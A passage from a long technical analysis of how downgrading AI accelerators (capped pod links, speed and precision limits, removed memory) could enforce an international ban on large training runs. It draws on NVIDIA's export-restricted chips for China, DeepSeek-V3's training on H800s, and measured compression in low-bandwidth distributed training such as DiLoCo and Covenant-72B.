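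Even if compression and other tricks made this 100 times faster, the developer would process 1,250 tokens per second, compared with about 2.6 million in Meta's run.

The comparison somewhat overstates the limit's effect, because a model spread over 128 pods could be much larger than Llama and so need more computation per token. With 128 times as many weights, processing 1,250 tokens per second would use about 6 percent of the computing power that Meta got from the same number of chips. That is a 16-fold slowdown in computation, compared with 2,000-fold in tokens. The conclusion probably still holds, because a model that size could process only about 40 billion tokens in a year, far too few to train it properly.

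Scher and Thiergart are less sure about future designs. The lists of numbers grow more slowly than the models, and new architectures might compress them further. A developer could also disguise training as inference by declaring a large batch and processing a small one. The limit would still slow the training, but by less than the first calculation suggests.

### Caps on speed and precision

A cap on operations per second has nearly the opposite effect to removing memory. If an H100 is limited to a fifth of its peak arithmetic rate, the corner of its roofline drops from 295 operations per byte to 59. Training takes five times as long. Decoding for a few dozen users stays below the corner and, in theory, does not slow down. Prompts do take longer to read. For a 70-billion-weight model on two H100s, the minimum time for 10,000 tokens rises from 0.7 seconds to 3.5.

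Imposing the cap by lowering the whole chip's clock would also slow the cache and the wiring between the computing blocks. When Ma and colleagues simulated cutting the clock of that wiring to an eighth, prefill lost 87 percent of its speed and decoding lost 59 percent. Disabling some of the tensor cores might slow prefill with less effect on decoding, but they did not simulate it.

A speed cap also slows training but does not prevent it. An owner can compensate for a fivefold cap by using five times as many chips or waiting five times as long. The link limit is harder to escape because additional pods contribute almost nothing to the same run. It is therefore the only one of the four limits that hinders large training runs much more than existing services, as an agreement meant to stop those runs while services continue would require. A speed cap hinders training only somewhat more than services,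 and lost memory bandwidth mostly hinders the services.

Limiting a chip to low-precision arithmetic no longer works well as a way to allow inference but prevent training. *Survey and Benchmarking of Machine Learning Accelerators* (2019) reported that training generally used more precise numbers than inference, so such a chip would then have been suitable for inference and little else. But NVIDIA built the H100's 8-bit floating-point formats for both purposes, and Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training in their estimates.

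The opposite limit disables the low-precision formats, which slows AI far more than scientific computing. In NVIDIA's launch figures, the H100 performs 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits but only 60 trillion at full 32-bit or 64-bit precision. Without the faster formats, the chip would lose about 94 percent of its training speed but still run most simulations normally. It could also still generate text for a handful of users, though not efficiently for a large number, because the corner would fall to about 18 operations per byte and only decoding for a few users stays below that.

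### Images, sparse models and reinforcement learning

The link calculation covers only text. At 125 kilobytes per second, a pod of 128 chips could send out one 1-megabyte image every eight seconds, and the link would be far too slow for video. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting many pods to text and supervising the others more closely. Another option is to loosen the limit only for incoming data, so that a model could take images as input but reply only in text.

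Llama 3.1 405B is also a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Many newer models are sparse, and use only a few of their groups of weights, called experts, at a time. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token. If each pod holds a full copy, a sparse model has many corrections to exchange for the amount of arithmetic it does, so the link limit hurts its training even more. At the same computing rate as Llama, a pod running DeepSeek-V3 would read about 11 times as many tokens, and without compression it would need around seven times the proposed limit. Losing memory also hurts sparse models badly, because the chips must hold every expert, including the idle ones.

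Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a trained model at tasks such as mathematics and programming, is harder to restrict with slow links. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Much of the computing is inference, spent writing the attempts. Pods behind slow links could do that part and send the text, which would fit within the limit, to a cluster elsewhere that updates the weights. The pods would then need the new weights. If the developer compressed the changes a hundredfold, they would arrive in 18 hours, or in seconds the next time someone turned the switch. Until then, the pods would use a slightly outdated model, which may or may not matter much.

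Scher and Thiergart see the same weakness with synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from. If generating this text came to take up most of the computation in training, limits on links would leave most of the work unaffected. Ansari worries more broadly that rules may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference as fine-tuning and inference both become more powerful.

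The draft agreement sets a stricter threshold, 10²³ operations, for further training of existing models. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, one pod of 128 H100s could reach it in about nine days. Removing memory might hinder this training more than ordinary training, because the model has to generate attempts at problems, which depends on memory bandwidth, but it would slow permitted inference just as much.

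## Chips made weaker for export to China, 2022 to 2026

NVIDIA has sold weakened accelerators in China since 2022 for commercial reasons. American export rules barred its best chips, so it made versions that fell just outside each rule. Chinese companies bought them and trained models on them. This is the closest thing to a large-scale test of downgrading, although nobody designed it as one.

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | NVLink, both directions | What NVIDIA changed |
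|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s | (original) |
| A800 | 4,992 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 400 GB/s | Links cut by a third |
| H100 | 15,824 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | (original) |
| H800 | 15,824 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s | Links cut by 56%, 64-bit arithmetic slowed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | H100's arithmetic cut by 85%, memory increased |
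| RTX Pro 6000 | about 8,000 | 96 GB | 1.8 TB/s | none | (original) |
| RTX Pro 6000D | unconfirmed | about 84 GB | 1.4 TB/s | none | Arithmetic and memory reduced |

The figures for the originals and the A800 come from NVIDIA's specifications for the server and workstation versions. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, confirms the H800's slower links. The H20's figures come from server makers' listings. NVIDIA has published little about the RTX Pro 6000D, so its row relies on press reports and is less certain.

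### Two limits joined by "and"

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for chips that reached both an arithmetic limit of 4,800, on the measure the Bureau later renamed TPP, and a limit of 600 gigabytes per second across all connections to other chips except memory. The A100 barely exceeded the arithmetic limit, and its NVLinks alone reached the connection limit.

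A chip needed a licence only if it reached both the arithmetic limit and the link-speed limit, so NVIDIA could avoid the requirement by lowering either speed. It slowed the links, and the A800 and H800 kept all the arithmetic speed that AI work uses. The H800 had more than three times the arithmetic limit but needed no licence, because its NVLinks and PCI Express connection together carry 528 gigabytes per second, which is below the link limit. An agreement worded the same way would let owners choose the cut that mattered least to them. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by covering any cluster that exceeds either the computing limit or the memory limit.

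The wording on links was also stricter in that it covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the prohibited speed, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide to the rule. Slowing the links with a setting that the buyer could change would therefore not have been enough to comply. But the Bureau of Industry and Security assumed that a chip's speed was the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, so the limit did not depend on any test of the hardware.

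### DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s

DeepSeek used the H800 to train DeepSeek-V3, its sparse model with 671 billion weights. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the chip-hours for each stage:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 |
| Final tuning | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

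The main training took about 54 days on 2,048 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost comes to $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training took about 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ in all. That is nearly four times the threshold at which MIRI's draft bans training, and the cluster would have passed that threshold in about 15 days.

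The H800's NVLink carries 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, compared with 450 for the H100's. DeepSeek could use about 160 of the 200. The slower links mattered most for tensor parallelism, a common method in which several chips share each large matrix and exchange results within every layer. DeepSeek gave up this method for training and instead divided the model by layers into 16 stages, with the experts in each stage spread over 64 chips in eight servers.

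Without tensor parallelism, each chip has to hold more of the model's layers, so DeepSeek also had to save memory. It recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them, and it kept a running average of the weights in the servers' CPU memory. It did most of the large multiplications with 8-bit numbers. In trials on smaller models, this changed the training error by less than 0.25 percent compared with 16-bit training.

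Spreading the experts over many servers creates heavy traffic, because each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, this communication took about as long as the computation. Doing one after the other would have left the chips idle about half the time. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, in which a chip computes on one batch of tokens while it exchanges data for another. DualPipe also feeds batches into the sequence of layers from both ends, which reduces the time chips sit idle but requires two copies of the weights.

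DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the network. Each token uses eight of 256 experts, plus one that every token shares. DeepSeek split the 256 experts evenly across eight servers, 32 on each, and limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A chip sends a token's data once to each of those servers over InfiniBand, the slower network that links the servers. NVLink then carries the data to the right chips within each server. A token's data therefore crosses InfiniBand at most four times instead of up to eight.

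Even the reduced NVLink was about four times as fast as one chip's InfiniBand connection to other servers. Zhao and colleagues write that they fitted eight 400-gigabit network cards to each server to make up for the lost NVLink speed. But NVIDIA's DGX H100, which has full-speed NVLink, also has eight network cards, so that number was not unusual.

### How much the slower links cost

Nobody trained the same model on full H100s, so the cap's effect on training can only be estimated. Dividing DeepSeek's total operations by its chip-hours gives an average of about 386 trillion operations per second for each H800. Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B, about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and 30.84 million H100-hours, give about 342 trillion for each H100. DeepSeek's rate was about 13 percent higher, although its chips had less than half the NVLink bandwidth.

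The comparison makes the H800 look somewhat better than it is, because DeepSeek did most of its large multiplications at 8 bits, which the chip can perform twice as fast as the 16-bit multiplications Meta used. On the other hand, a sparse model needs more communication for each operation, which makes it harder to keep the chips busy. DeepSeek also set aside up to 20 of each chip's 132 computing blocks (15 percent) to handle communication during training, though an H100 cluster with the same network would probably have needed to set aside some blocks too.

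The engineering took skilled people and an unknown amount of time. But much of it was software, which has to be written only once, and DeepSeek published its communication library and its code for 8-bit multiplication. Other developers with the same chips could build on that code.

Limits on the number of chips may have constrained DeepSeek more. Its network design could connect 16,384 accelerators, but Zhao and colleagues report that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited the cluster to just over two thousand. With eight times as many chips, DeepSeek might have used the same methods to train a far larger model, or the same model in about a week.

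DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that a capable team can still train a large model when a mild cap on the links inside a server leaves each chip with 44 percent of its NVLink bandwidth. However, it is only one run, and the figures come from the company that did it.

DeepSeek's results with the H800 are not evidence against the pod limit of 1 megabit per second, because the H800's cap applies to a different link. That cap affects traffic among the eight chips in a server and still allows each chip 200 gigabytes per second in each direction. The pod limit would apply to traffic leaving a group of about 128 chips, and would allow 125 kilobytes per second for the whole group. DeepSeek's network between servers ran at its full speed of 50 gigabytes per second for each chip, so 128 chips could send out about 50 million times as much data as the pod limit allows.

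Pods of 128 chips would be too small for part of DeepSeek's system, however. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how the company runs its models on H800s, using groups of 32 chips to read prompts and groups of 144 to write answers. A smaller group could hold the model, since the weights take up only about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits, but each chip would have to hold more experts and would probably work less efficiently.

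Fast links also matter more for serving a sparse model than the text going in and out would suggest. Zhao and colleagues calculated the shortest time in which chips could exchange one layer's data if each was handling 32 tokens. The data for a token consists of about 7,000 numbers, and takes one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. Each token goes to nine experts:

(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 GB/s = 121 microseconds

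The method alternates between two batches, so each of the model's 61 layers takes twice as long. Each token takes 14.8 milliseconds, which limits a user to at most about 67 tokens per second. With links of 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, the theoretical maximum rises to about 1,200. An agreement that slowed the links inside pods as well as between them could therefore seriously harm existing services.

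### The H20: slow arithmetic and fast memory

The 2022 rule lasted a year in its original form. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the rule's test with a simpler one that no longer included links between chips. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough on its own to require a licence, so the rule covered both the A800 and the H800. According to Export Compliance Daily, the Bureau wanted to control chips that fell below the old limits but were still useful for training advanced AI.

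For chips with a TPP below 4,800, the rule used performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. Such a chip needed a licence if its TPP was between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density was at least 1.6, or if its TPP was between 1,600 and 2,400 and its density was at least 3.2. Without the density test, a manufacturer could have split the computing power of a restricted chip across many small chips, each under the TPP limit.

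The H20 fits into the gap. It uses the H100's die of 814 square millimetres, so its density is:

2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

That is below 3.2, and its TPP is just under 2,400. The same TPP on a die half the size would have required a licence. The rule therefore favoured selling a large die with most of its arithmetic disabled, much as an agreement on downgrading would.

But the Bureau's rules no longer limited link speed and had never limited memory, so NVIDIA gave the H20 the H100's full NVLink speed, 20 percent more memory and 19 percent more memory bandwidth. The H20's roofline corner is at 37 operations per byte, compared with 295 for the H100. The chip is similar to the capped H100 in the previous section, but with more memory.

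An H20 can do about 15 percent as much training as an H100, because training depends mostly on arithmetic, but it can sometimes generate more text than an H100. The table applies the formulas from the previous section to a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights and conversations of 4,000 tokens each. The results are theoretical best cases that ignore communication between the two chips running the model.

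| | Two H100s | Two H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read a prompt of 10,000 tokens | 0.7 s | 4.7 s |
| Conversations that fit in memory | 15 | 39 |
| Tokens written per second, all users together | about 630 | about 1,630 |

The two H20s generate about 2.6 times as much text as the two H100s, mainly because they have more than twice as much memory left for conversations after storing the model's weights. This advantage depends on the model and how it is stored. With 8-bit weights, both pairs have much more free memory, and the H20s generate only about a third more text. A service whose users submit long documents and want short answers would still do better with H100s.

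The H20 is much weaker than the H100 for some work and somewhat stronger for other work. An agreement that counted only TPP would treat it as about a seventh of an H100. MIRI's draft would restrict it more, because the draft has a memory threshold of 1,280 gigabytes. An owner could keep 16 H100s in one place without monitoring, but only 13 H20s, since 14 would exceed that threshold.

The H20 generates text well, which also makes it useful for reinforcement learning. An owner can still use H20s for ordinary training by buying more of them. Matching the peak arithmetic of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take about 13,700 H20s, whose fast NVLink would make them easier to use together. A Reuters report carried by Fidelity, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, quotes a group that said the Chinese company Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility used to train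 a large model.

### Licences for memory bandwidth

In April 2025 the American government changed its export controls again, this time to cover chip features that the 2023 rule had not restricted. NVIDIA reported in a securities filing that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308.

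NVIDIA sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended that month, and recorded a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it no longer expected to need (NVIDIA, 2025). The US government allowed sales again that summer.

NVIDIA made the RTX Pro 6000D in response to the April requirement. It uses GDDR, a type of memory that sits on the circuit board around the processor's package instead of inside it. The H20's strength was its memory bandwidth, but the RTX Pro 6000D reportedly has 1.4 terabytes per second, about a third as much, and it has no NVLink. Its bandwidth is close to the 1.34 terabytes per second of the previous section's H100 with two memory stacks left. With a model of 8 billion 16-bit weights, the RTX Pro 6000D could generate at most about 88 tokens per second for one user, compared with 250 for the H20.

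NVIDIA also wanted to sell China a reduced version of Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. This chip, the B30A, reportedly has one processor die where the full product has two. Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025) described a report that the White House would not permit the sale, although NVIDIA had already given samples to several customers. A large enough cluster of the chips could train large language models. NVIDIA was changing the design in the hope that the White House would reconsider.

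President Trump announced in December 2025 that NVIDIA could sell selected Chinese customers the H200, an older chip at full strength rather than a new, weaker one. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported that each chip had to pass through the United States for inspection and that the government would collect a 25 percent duty there. The H200 has almost the same TPP as the H100. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a post on an equipment installer's blog, gives it 141 gigabytes of memory and 4.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, which makes it better than an H100 for most purposes.

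The January 2026 rule put this decision into regulations, with ceilings of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth. The H200 is at about three-quarters of both ceilings. AMD's MI325X, the other chip the rule names, has a TPP of 20,800 by Introl's figures, 1 percent below the limit. The bandwidth ceiling covers GDDR as well as HBM, so switching memory types doesn't avoid it. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* argues that memory bandwidth matters for training too, because more bandwidth allows larger models and helps with sparse ones.

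Some of the rule's other conditions discourage special export versions. A chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule. The total computing power of a product's exports to China can't exceed half of what American customers have bought in that product. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, so it couldn't be exported, however weak it was. Exporters must also explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, whereas a brochure was enough in 2022.

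These sales did not last long. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that NVIDIA sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October 2026, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them. China had been restricting imports to encourage the use of its own processors, and around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. By TPP, that is about 600,000 H100-equivalents.

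The government never granted NVIDIA's request to sell Blackwell chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models, which suggest that the developers trained them on Blackwell chips anyway. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau issued another rule, aimed at Chinese companies that use restricted chips remotely in foreign data centres.

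### How NVIDIA made the cuts

Much less is publicly known about how NVIDIA limited these chips than about how fast they run. The H800's 400 gigabytes per second matches the full speed of eight of the H100's 18 NVLink connections. This suggests that NVIDIA disabled the other ten, but it is unclear from the total whether it did so with fuses, in firmware or in the wiring of the package. The 2022 rule's wording on programmable chips would have given NVIDIA a strong reason to choose a method that customers could not undo.

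The H20 seems to be weakened in at least two ways. Software running on the chip detects 78 working blocks, compared with 132 on an H100. Disabling the other 54 would alone lower the TPP to about 9,350, but the actual figure is 2,368, so the tensor cores in the remaining blocks must run at about a quarter of their normal rate. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have explained how it slows them.

There also seems to be no public account of anyone restoring an A800, H800 or H20 to full speed. The incentive was considerable, at least for the H20, because full restoration would have made its arithmetic more than six times as fast. DeepSeek's programmers wrote low-level code for the H800 and redesigned their model and training software around its slow links. If there had been an easy way to lift the cap on link speed, they would have had good reason to use it.

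That is only weak evidence that the cuts are hard to reverse. A company that succeeded would have good reasons to keep quiet, including its relationship with NVIDIA. Buyers who wanted full-speed chips could also smuggle them in or rent them abroad, which may have been easier than attacking a fuse or a signature check. Under an agreement that covered every country, those alternatives would be scarcer, so reversal would be more attractive. Some H20s may also contain dies with defective blocks, which nobody could restore.

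The more serious limitation is that NVIDIA weakened all these chips before selling them. It had the design files, signing keys and factory equipment, and could set fuses or choose different parts during production. An agreement would have to deal with chips that are already installed. NVIDIA also didn't make any of the variants by removing HBM from a finished package. The H20 has more memory than the H100, and NVIDIA designed the RTX Pro 6000D without HBM.

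## Experiments in training across slow links

Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 megabit per second for each pod assumes that a developer could cut the traffic between pods by a factor of 10,000. That figure is a rough estimate from 2024, based mostly on small models. Developers have since trained much larger models over slow links, and the largest reduction measured at that scale is a factor of about 2,200. The limit therefore still holds for pods of 128 chips, but it is much less safe for pods of eight or sixteen.

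### How DiLoCo works

Most of these experiments build on a method from Google DeepMind that Douillard, Feng and colleagues described in *DiLoCo* (2023). Several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and their own share of the training text. Each group trains alone for a fixed number of steps and then subtracts its current weights from the weights it started with. The groups average these differences, apply the average to the starting weights, and all continue from the result. For M groups:

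average change = (1/M) × sum over all groups of (starting weights − current weights)

new starting weights = OuterOpt(starting weights, average change)

An exchange is as large as in ordinary data-parallel training, but if it happens only once every 500 steps, the traffic falls 500-fold.

The method uses two optimisers, which are rules for turning corrections into changes in the weights. Within each group, the inner optimiser is AdamW, a standard choice that scales each weight's change according to a running record of its past corrections. When the groups exchange their changes, the outer optimiser (OuterOpt in the formula) treats the average change as a correction and applies Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the earlier changes so that steady movement in one direction builds up. Simply averaging the weights also works but produces a noticeably worse model.

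The copies drift apart while the groups train alone, so the result differs slightly from that of ordinary training. The experiments mostly test how long the groups can go without an exchange, and how roughly they can round off what they send, before the model gets worse.

### From 150 million weights to 10 billion

The 2023 experiment trained a model with 150 million weights across eight groups, with 500 steps between exchanges, and the model was as good as one from ordinary training. Scher and Thiergart cite a follow-up using a model with 1.1 billion weights, where the method did less well. The model was slightly worse than an ordinary one with 125 steps between exchanges, and worse still with 500.

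*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes using the method to train a model, INTELLECT-1, over the public internet. Up to 14 servers, each with eight H100s, trained the model's 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens. Every 100 steps, the servers rounded their changes to the weights to 8 bits and exchanged them. They trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent about 8 minutes on the exchange, so the chips were idle for 18 percent of the time. Sending 10 gigabytes in 8 minutes takes a link of at least 160 megabits per second.

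Nobody trained a second copy of INTELLECT-1 in the ordinary way for comparison. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the model is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, an ordinary model from around the same time that took a similar amount of computing. The slow links therefore seem to have had little effect on INTELLECT-1's capability, although a comparison between two unrelated models can't measure that effect exactly.

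### Sending the model in pieces

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but not the peak, because each group sends its whole update at once and waits. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the model into fragments and exchanges them in turn while the chips continue training. With the exchanged values rounded to 4 bits, this method needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data-parallel training, according to Epoch AI.

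Training during the exchange works only if the exchange is short. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a recommended maximum of five steps, because the model gets worse if the updates arrive later. In the paper's test of a five-step overlap on a model with 1.5 billion weights, without dividing the model into fragments, training broke down after about 900 steps. Five steps of Meta's Llama run take 31 seconds. In that time, a link of 1 megabit per second carries about 4 megabytes, a tiny part of any useful update. Overlap therefore gives a developer almost no help against the pod limit.

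Splitting training across more groups also increases the computing needed. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) studied how DiLoCo behaves as models grow in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. From their results, Epoch AI calculates that eight groups need about 1.5 times as much computing as one group to produce an equally good model. If the penalty keeps growing at the same rate, 128 groups would need about 2.6 times as much and 10,000 groups about 6 times. These are significant increases, but a government with spare chips could supply the extra computing.

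In Google's latest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), the groups no longer wait for one another. They exchange each of the model's 24 fragments every 24 steps through a central program, which runs on conventional processors and collects fragments from whichever groups are ready. The researchers compared this method, using eight groups, with ordinary training at three model sizes. The table gives average scores on two sets of tests.

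| Weights | Training tokens | Text, ordinary | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Images, ordinary | Images, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The text scores are about equal, and the image scores are slightly lower at every size. With the 2-billion-weight model, rounding the exchanged changes from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss (the usual measure of prediction error) by only 0.09 percent. Rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent and rounding to 1 bit by 83 percent, so simple rounding seems to have reached its limit.

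The same team trained a model with 12 billion weights on eight groups of chips spread across the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, gives the link speed as 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was about as fast as with all the chips in one place, and more than ten times as fast as ordinary training over the same links. This was a test of speed, and its published results don't include the model's quality.

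### Covenant-72B

The largest run over the internet so far trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain scheme rewarded useful contributions. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, up to 20 at a time. Each had at least eight B200s, a newer NVIDIA chip with more than twice the memory of an H100.

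The groups exchanged changes every 30 steps, using a method called SparseLoCo that discards most of each update. It divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position in the block:

64 × (2 + 12) bits ÷ 4,096 weights = 0.22 bits per weight

Each group keeps a record of what it did not send and adds most of it to the next update, a technique called error feedback. This is probably the main reason 2-bit numbers worked here when they failed in Google's test.

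Lidin and colleagues report that the groups trained for 20 minutes at a time and then took 70 seconds to exchange updates, so the chips were busy about 94.5 percent of the time. They assume links of 110 megabits per second for sending and 500 for receiving, which are too slow for a 70-second exchange. At 0.22 bits per weight, an update is about 2 gigabytes and would take 143 seconds to send. Receiving the updates of 19 other groups would take about ten minutes. The real links were probably faster. The size of the updates is a firmer basis for a calculation because it follows from the method itself.

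Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Meta's LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6 after ordinary training on almost twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3. The two models learned from different data, and Meta's dates from 2023, so these scores show that the method can produce a competent large model but do not measure how much the slow links reduced performance.

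The next table compares the traffic in these runs with ordinary training that exchanges 16-bit numbers at every step.

| Run | Weights | Groups | Steps between exchanges | Saving in traffic | Quality against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 2023 | 150 million | 8 | 500 | 500-fold | About equal |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 | 100 | 200-fold | No matched run |
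| Decoupled DiLoCo at 4 bits, 2026 | 2 billion | 8 | 24 | 96-fold | About equal on text |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 | 30 | 2,200-fold | No matched run |

Lidin and colleagues report more than 146-fold compression relative to 32-bit numbers. This is 73-fold relative to the 16-bit numbers in Scher and Thiergart's calculation, and exchanging data every 30 steps brings the total reduction to about 2,200-fold.

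### The pod limit with measured savings

Covenant's savings can go straight into the bandwidth formula for Llama 3.1 405B on pods of 128 H100s:

812 GB ÷ (73 × 30 × 6.2 s) = 60 MB/s

That is about 480 megabits per second, roughly four and a half times what Scher and Thiergart estimated for compressed training. At 1 megabit per second, a single exchange would take about a day. To keep its chips busy, a pod would have to train alone for about 14,000 steps between exchanges, compared with 30 in the Covenant run and 500 in the longest successful test.

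A developer might combine Covenant's compression with the 500 steps of the original DiLoCo. The pod would then need 29 megabits per second, still 29 times the limit, and the combination might not work on a large model. The lowest link speed listed in Google's simulations of a 5-billion-weight model is 30 megabits per second, also far above the limit, and at that speed the chips would compute only half the time.

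If the pod and the amount of text per step stay the same, the required speed hardly depends on the size of the model, so the limit holds by the same margin for a model with 72 billion weights as for one with 405 billion. Nobody has published a test of the savings above 72 billion weights, so the figure for Llama is an extrapolation.

The size of the pod matters much more. One of Covenant's groups produced 2 gigabytes of updates every 20 minutes, an average of 13 megabits per second. That is 13 times the limit instead of 480 times, partly because eight B200s take much longer per step than 128 H100s, and partly because each group processed more text per step. If the group had trained for about 400 steps between exchanges instead of 30, it could have sent its updates over a link of 1 megabit per second. DiLoCo has worked with longer gaps, but only on a very small model.

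Pods of 16 H100s would fit the draft agreement's training threshold better than pods of 128, but they would also need a lower link limit. At the rate Meta reported, 16 chips read text at about 85 kilobits per second, so a limit of 125 kilobits per second would leave the same headroom for inference as the limit for pods of 128. It would also raise the margin against Covenant's method from 13-fold to about 100-fold.

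Receiving updates is harder than sending them, which helps the limit work. In the Covenant run, each group downloaded the updates of all the others, up to 37 gigabytes per round. A central server could add the updates together first, but different groups send changes to different weights, so the combined update would be larger than any single one unless the server compressed it again.

Reinforcement learning has also been tested over the internet. According to Epoch AI, the INTELLECT-2 project used more than 800 nodes to improve a model with 32 billion weights. Most of the nodes only generated attempts at problems, using versions of the model that could be a few steps out of date. Generating these attempts took four times as much computing as the training itself. Under the pod limit, sending the nodes all 64 gigabytes of new weights would take about six days without compression.

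### How much model fits in a group

In DiLoCo and its close relatives, each group has to hold the whole model. *FoMoE* (2026) notes that several later systems also rely on full copies. Training takes 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a group's memory limits the size of the model it can train, and removing HBM lowers that limit.

| Chips in the group | Largest model, 80 GB per chip | Largest model, 32 GB per chip |
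|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 billion weights | 16 billion weights |
| 16 | 80 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
| 128 | 640 billion weights | 256 billion weights |

These are upper bounds, because the chips also need working space. By the same rule, Covenant-72B needs about 1,150 gigabytes. Eight B200s have enough memory for that, but eight H100s don't.

Removing three of the five memory stacks from each chip would leave a pod of 128 chips with too little memory to train Llama 3.1 405B, but enough to train a very large model. The effect is greater in small groups of chips, where the link limit is weakest. However, removing memory doesn't limit how much a model is trained, only its size. A model with 16 billion weights would pass the draft agreement's threshold of 10²⁴ operations after about 10 trillion tokens, and a developer who can't build a larger model might well train a small one for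 that long.

Owners can also get around part of the memory limit by using the server's ordinary memory. Covenant's groups moved the error-feedback record there during training and the optimiser's records during the exchange. The optimiser typically takes up about 12 of the 16 bytes per weight, and the chips need those bytes only when they update the weights. If the optimiser's data were kept in server memory, eight chips with 32 gigabytes each could hold up to 64 billion weights instead of 16 billion. Training would slow down because the data would cross PCI Express at every step, but that connection is thousands of times faster than the links between groups in these experiments. An agreement that removed HBM would therefore have to consider the rest of the server's memory too.

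The other way around the limit is to split one copy of the model across several groups. *Agora* (2026) explains why developers normally do this only over fast links: the chips have to advance together, they exchange large volumes of data, and one slow device holds up all the others. Suppose two of Covenant's groups had each held half of the layers. Together they would have processed about 20,000 tokens per second, and the intermediate result for each token is a list of 8,192 numbers:

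20,000 tokens per second × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes = 330 MB/s

That is about 2.6 gigabits per second in each direction, 200 times the traffic of one of Covenant's actual groups. According to Epoch AI, the company Pluralis Research has shrunk these lists up to 100-fold and trained a model with 8 billion weights this way. The same reduction would cut the traffic to 26 megabits per second, twice the traffic of a group that holds the whole model and 26 times the pod limit.

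The two downgrades therefore reinforce each other in small groups. Removing memory forces a developer to train a smaller model or split the model up, and splitting it requires more of the bandwidth that the link limit takes away. This effect may weaken as models grow. Doubling a model's width doubles the length of each list but quadruples the arithmetic per token, so a wider model spends a smaller share of its time on communication. Some projects also place different experts of a sparse model in different groups, so no group has to hold them all.

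### How far this kind of training could grow

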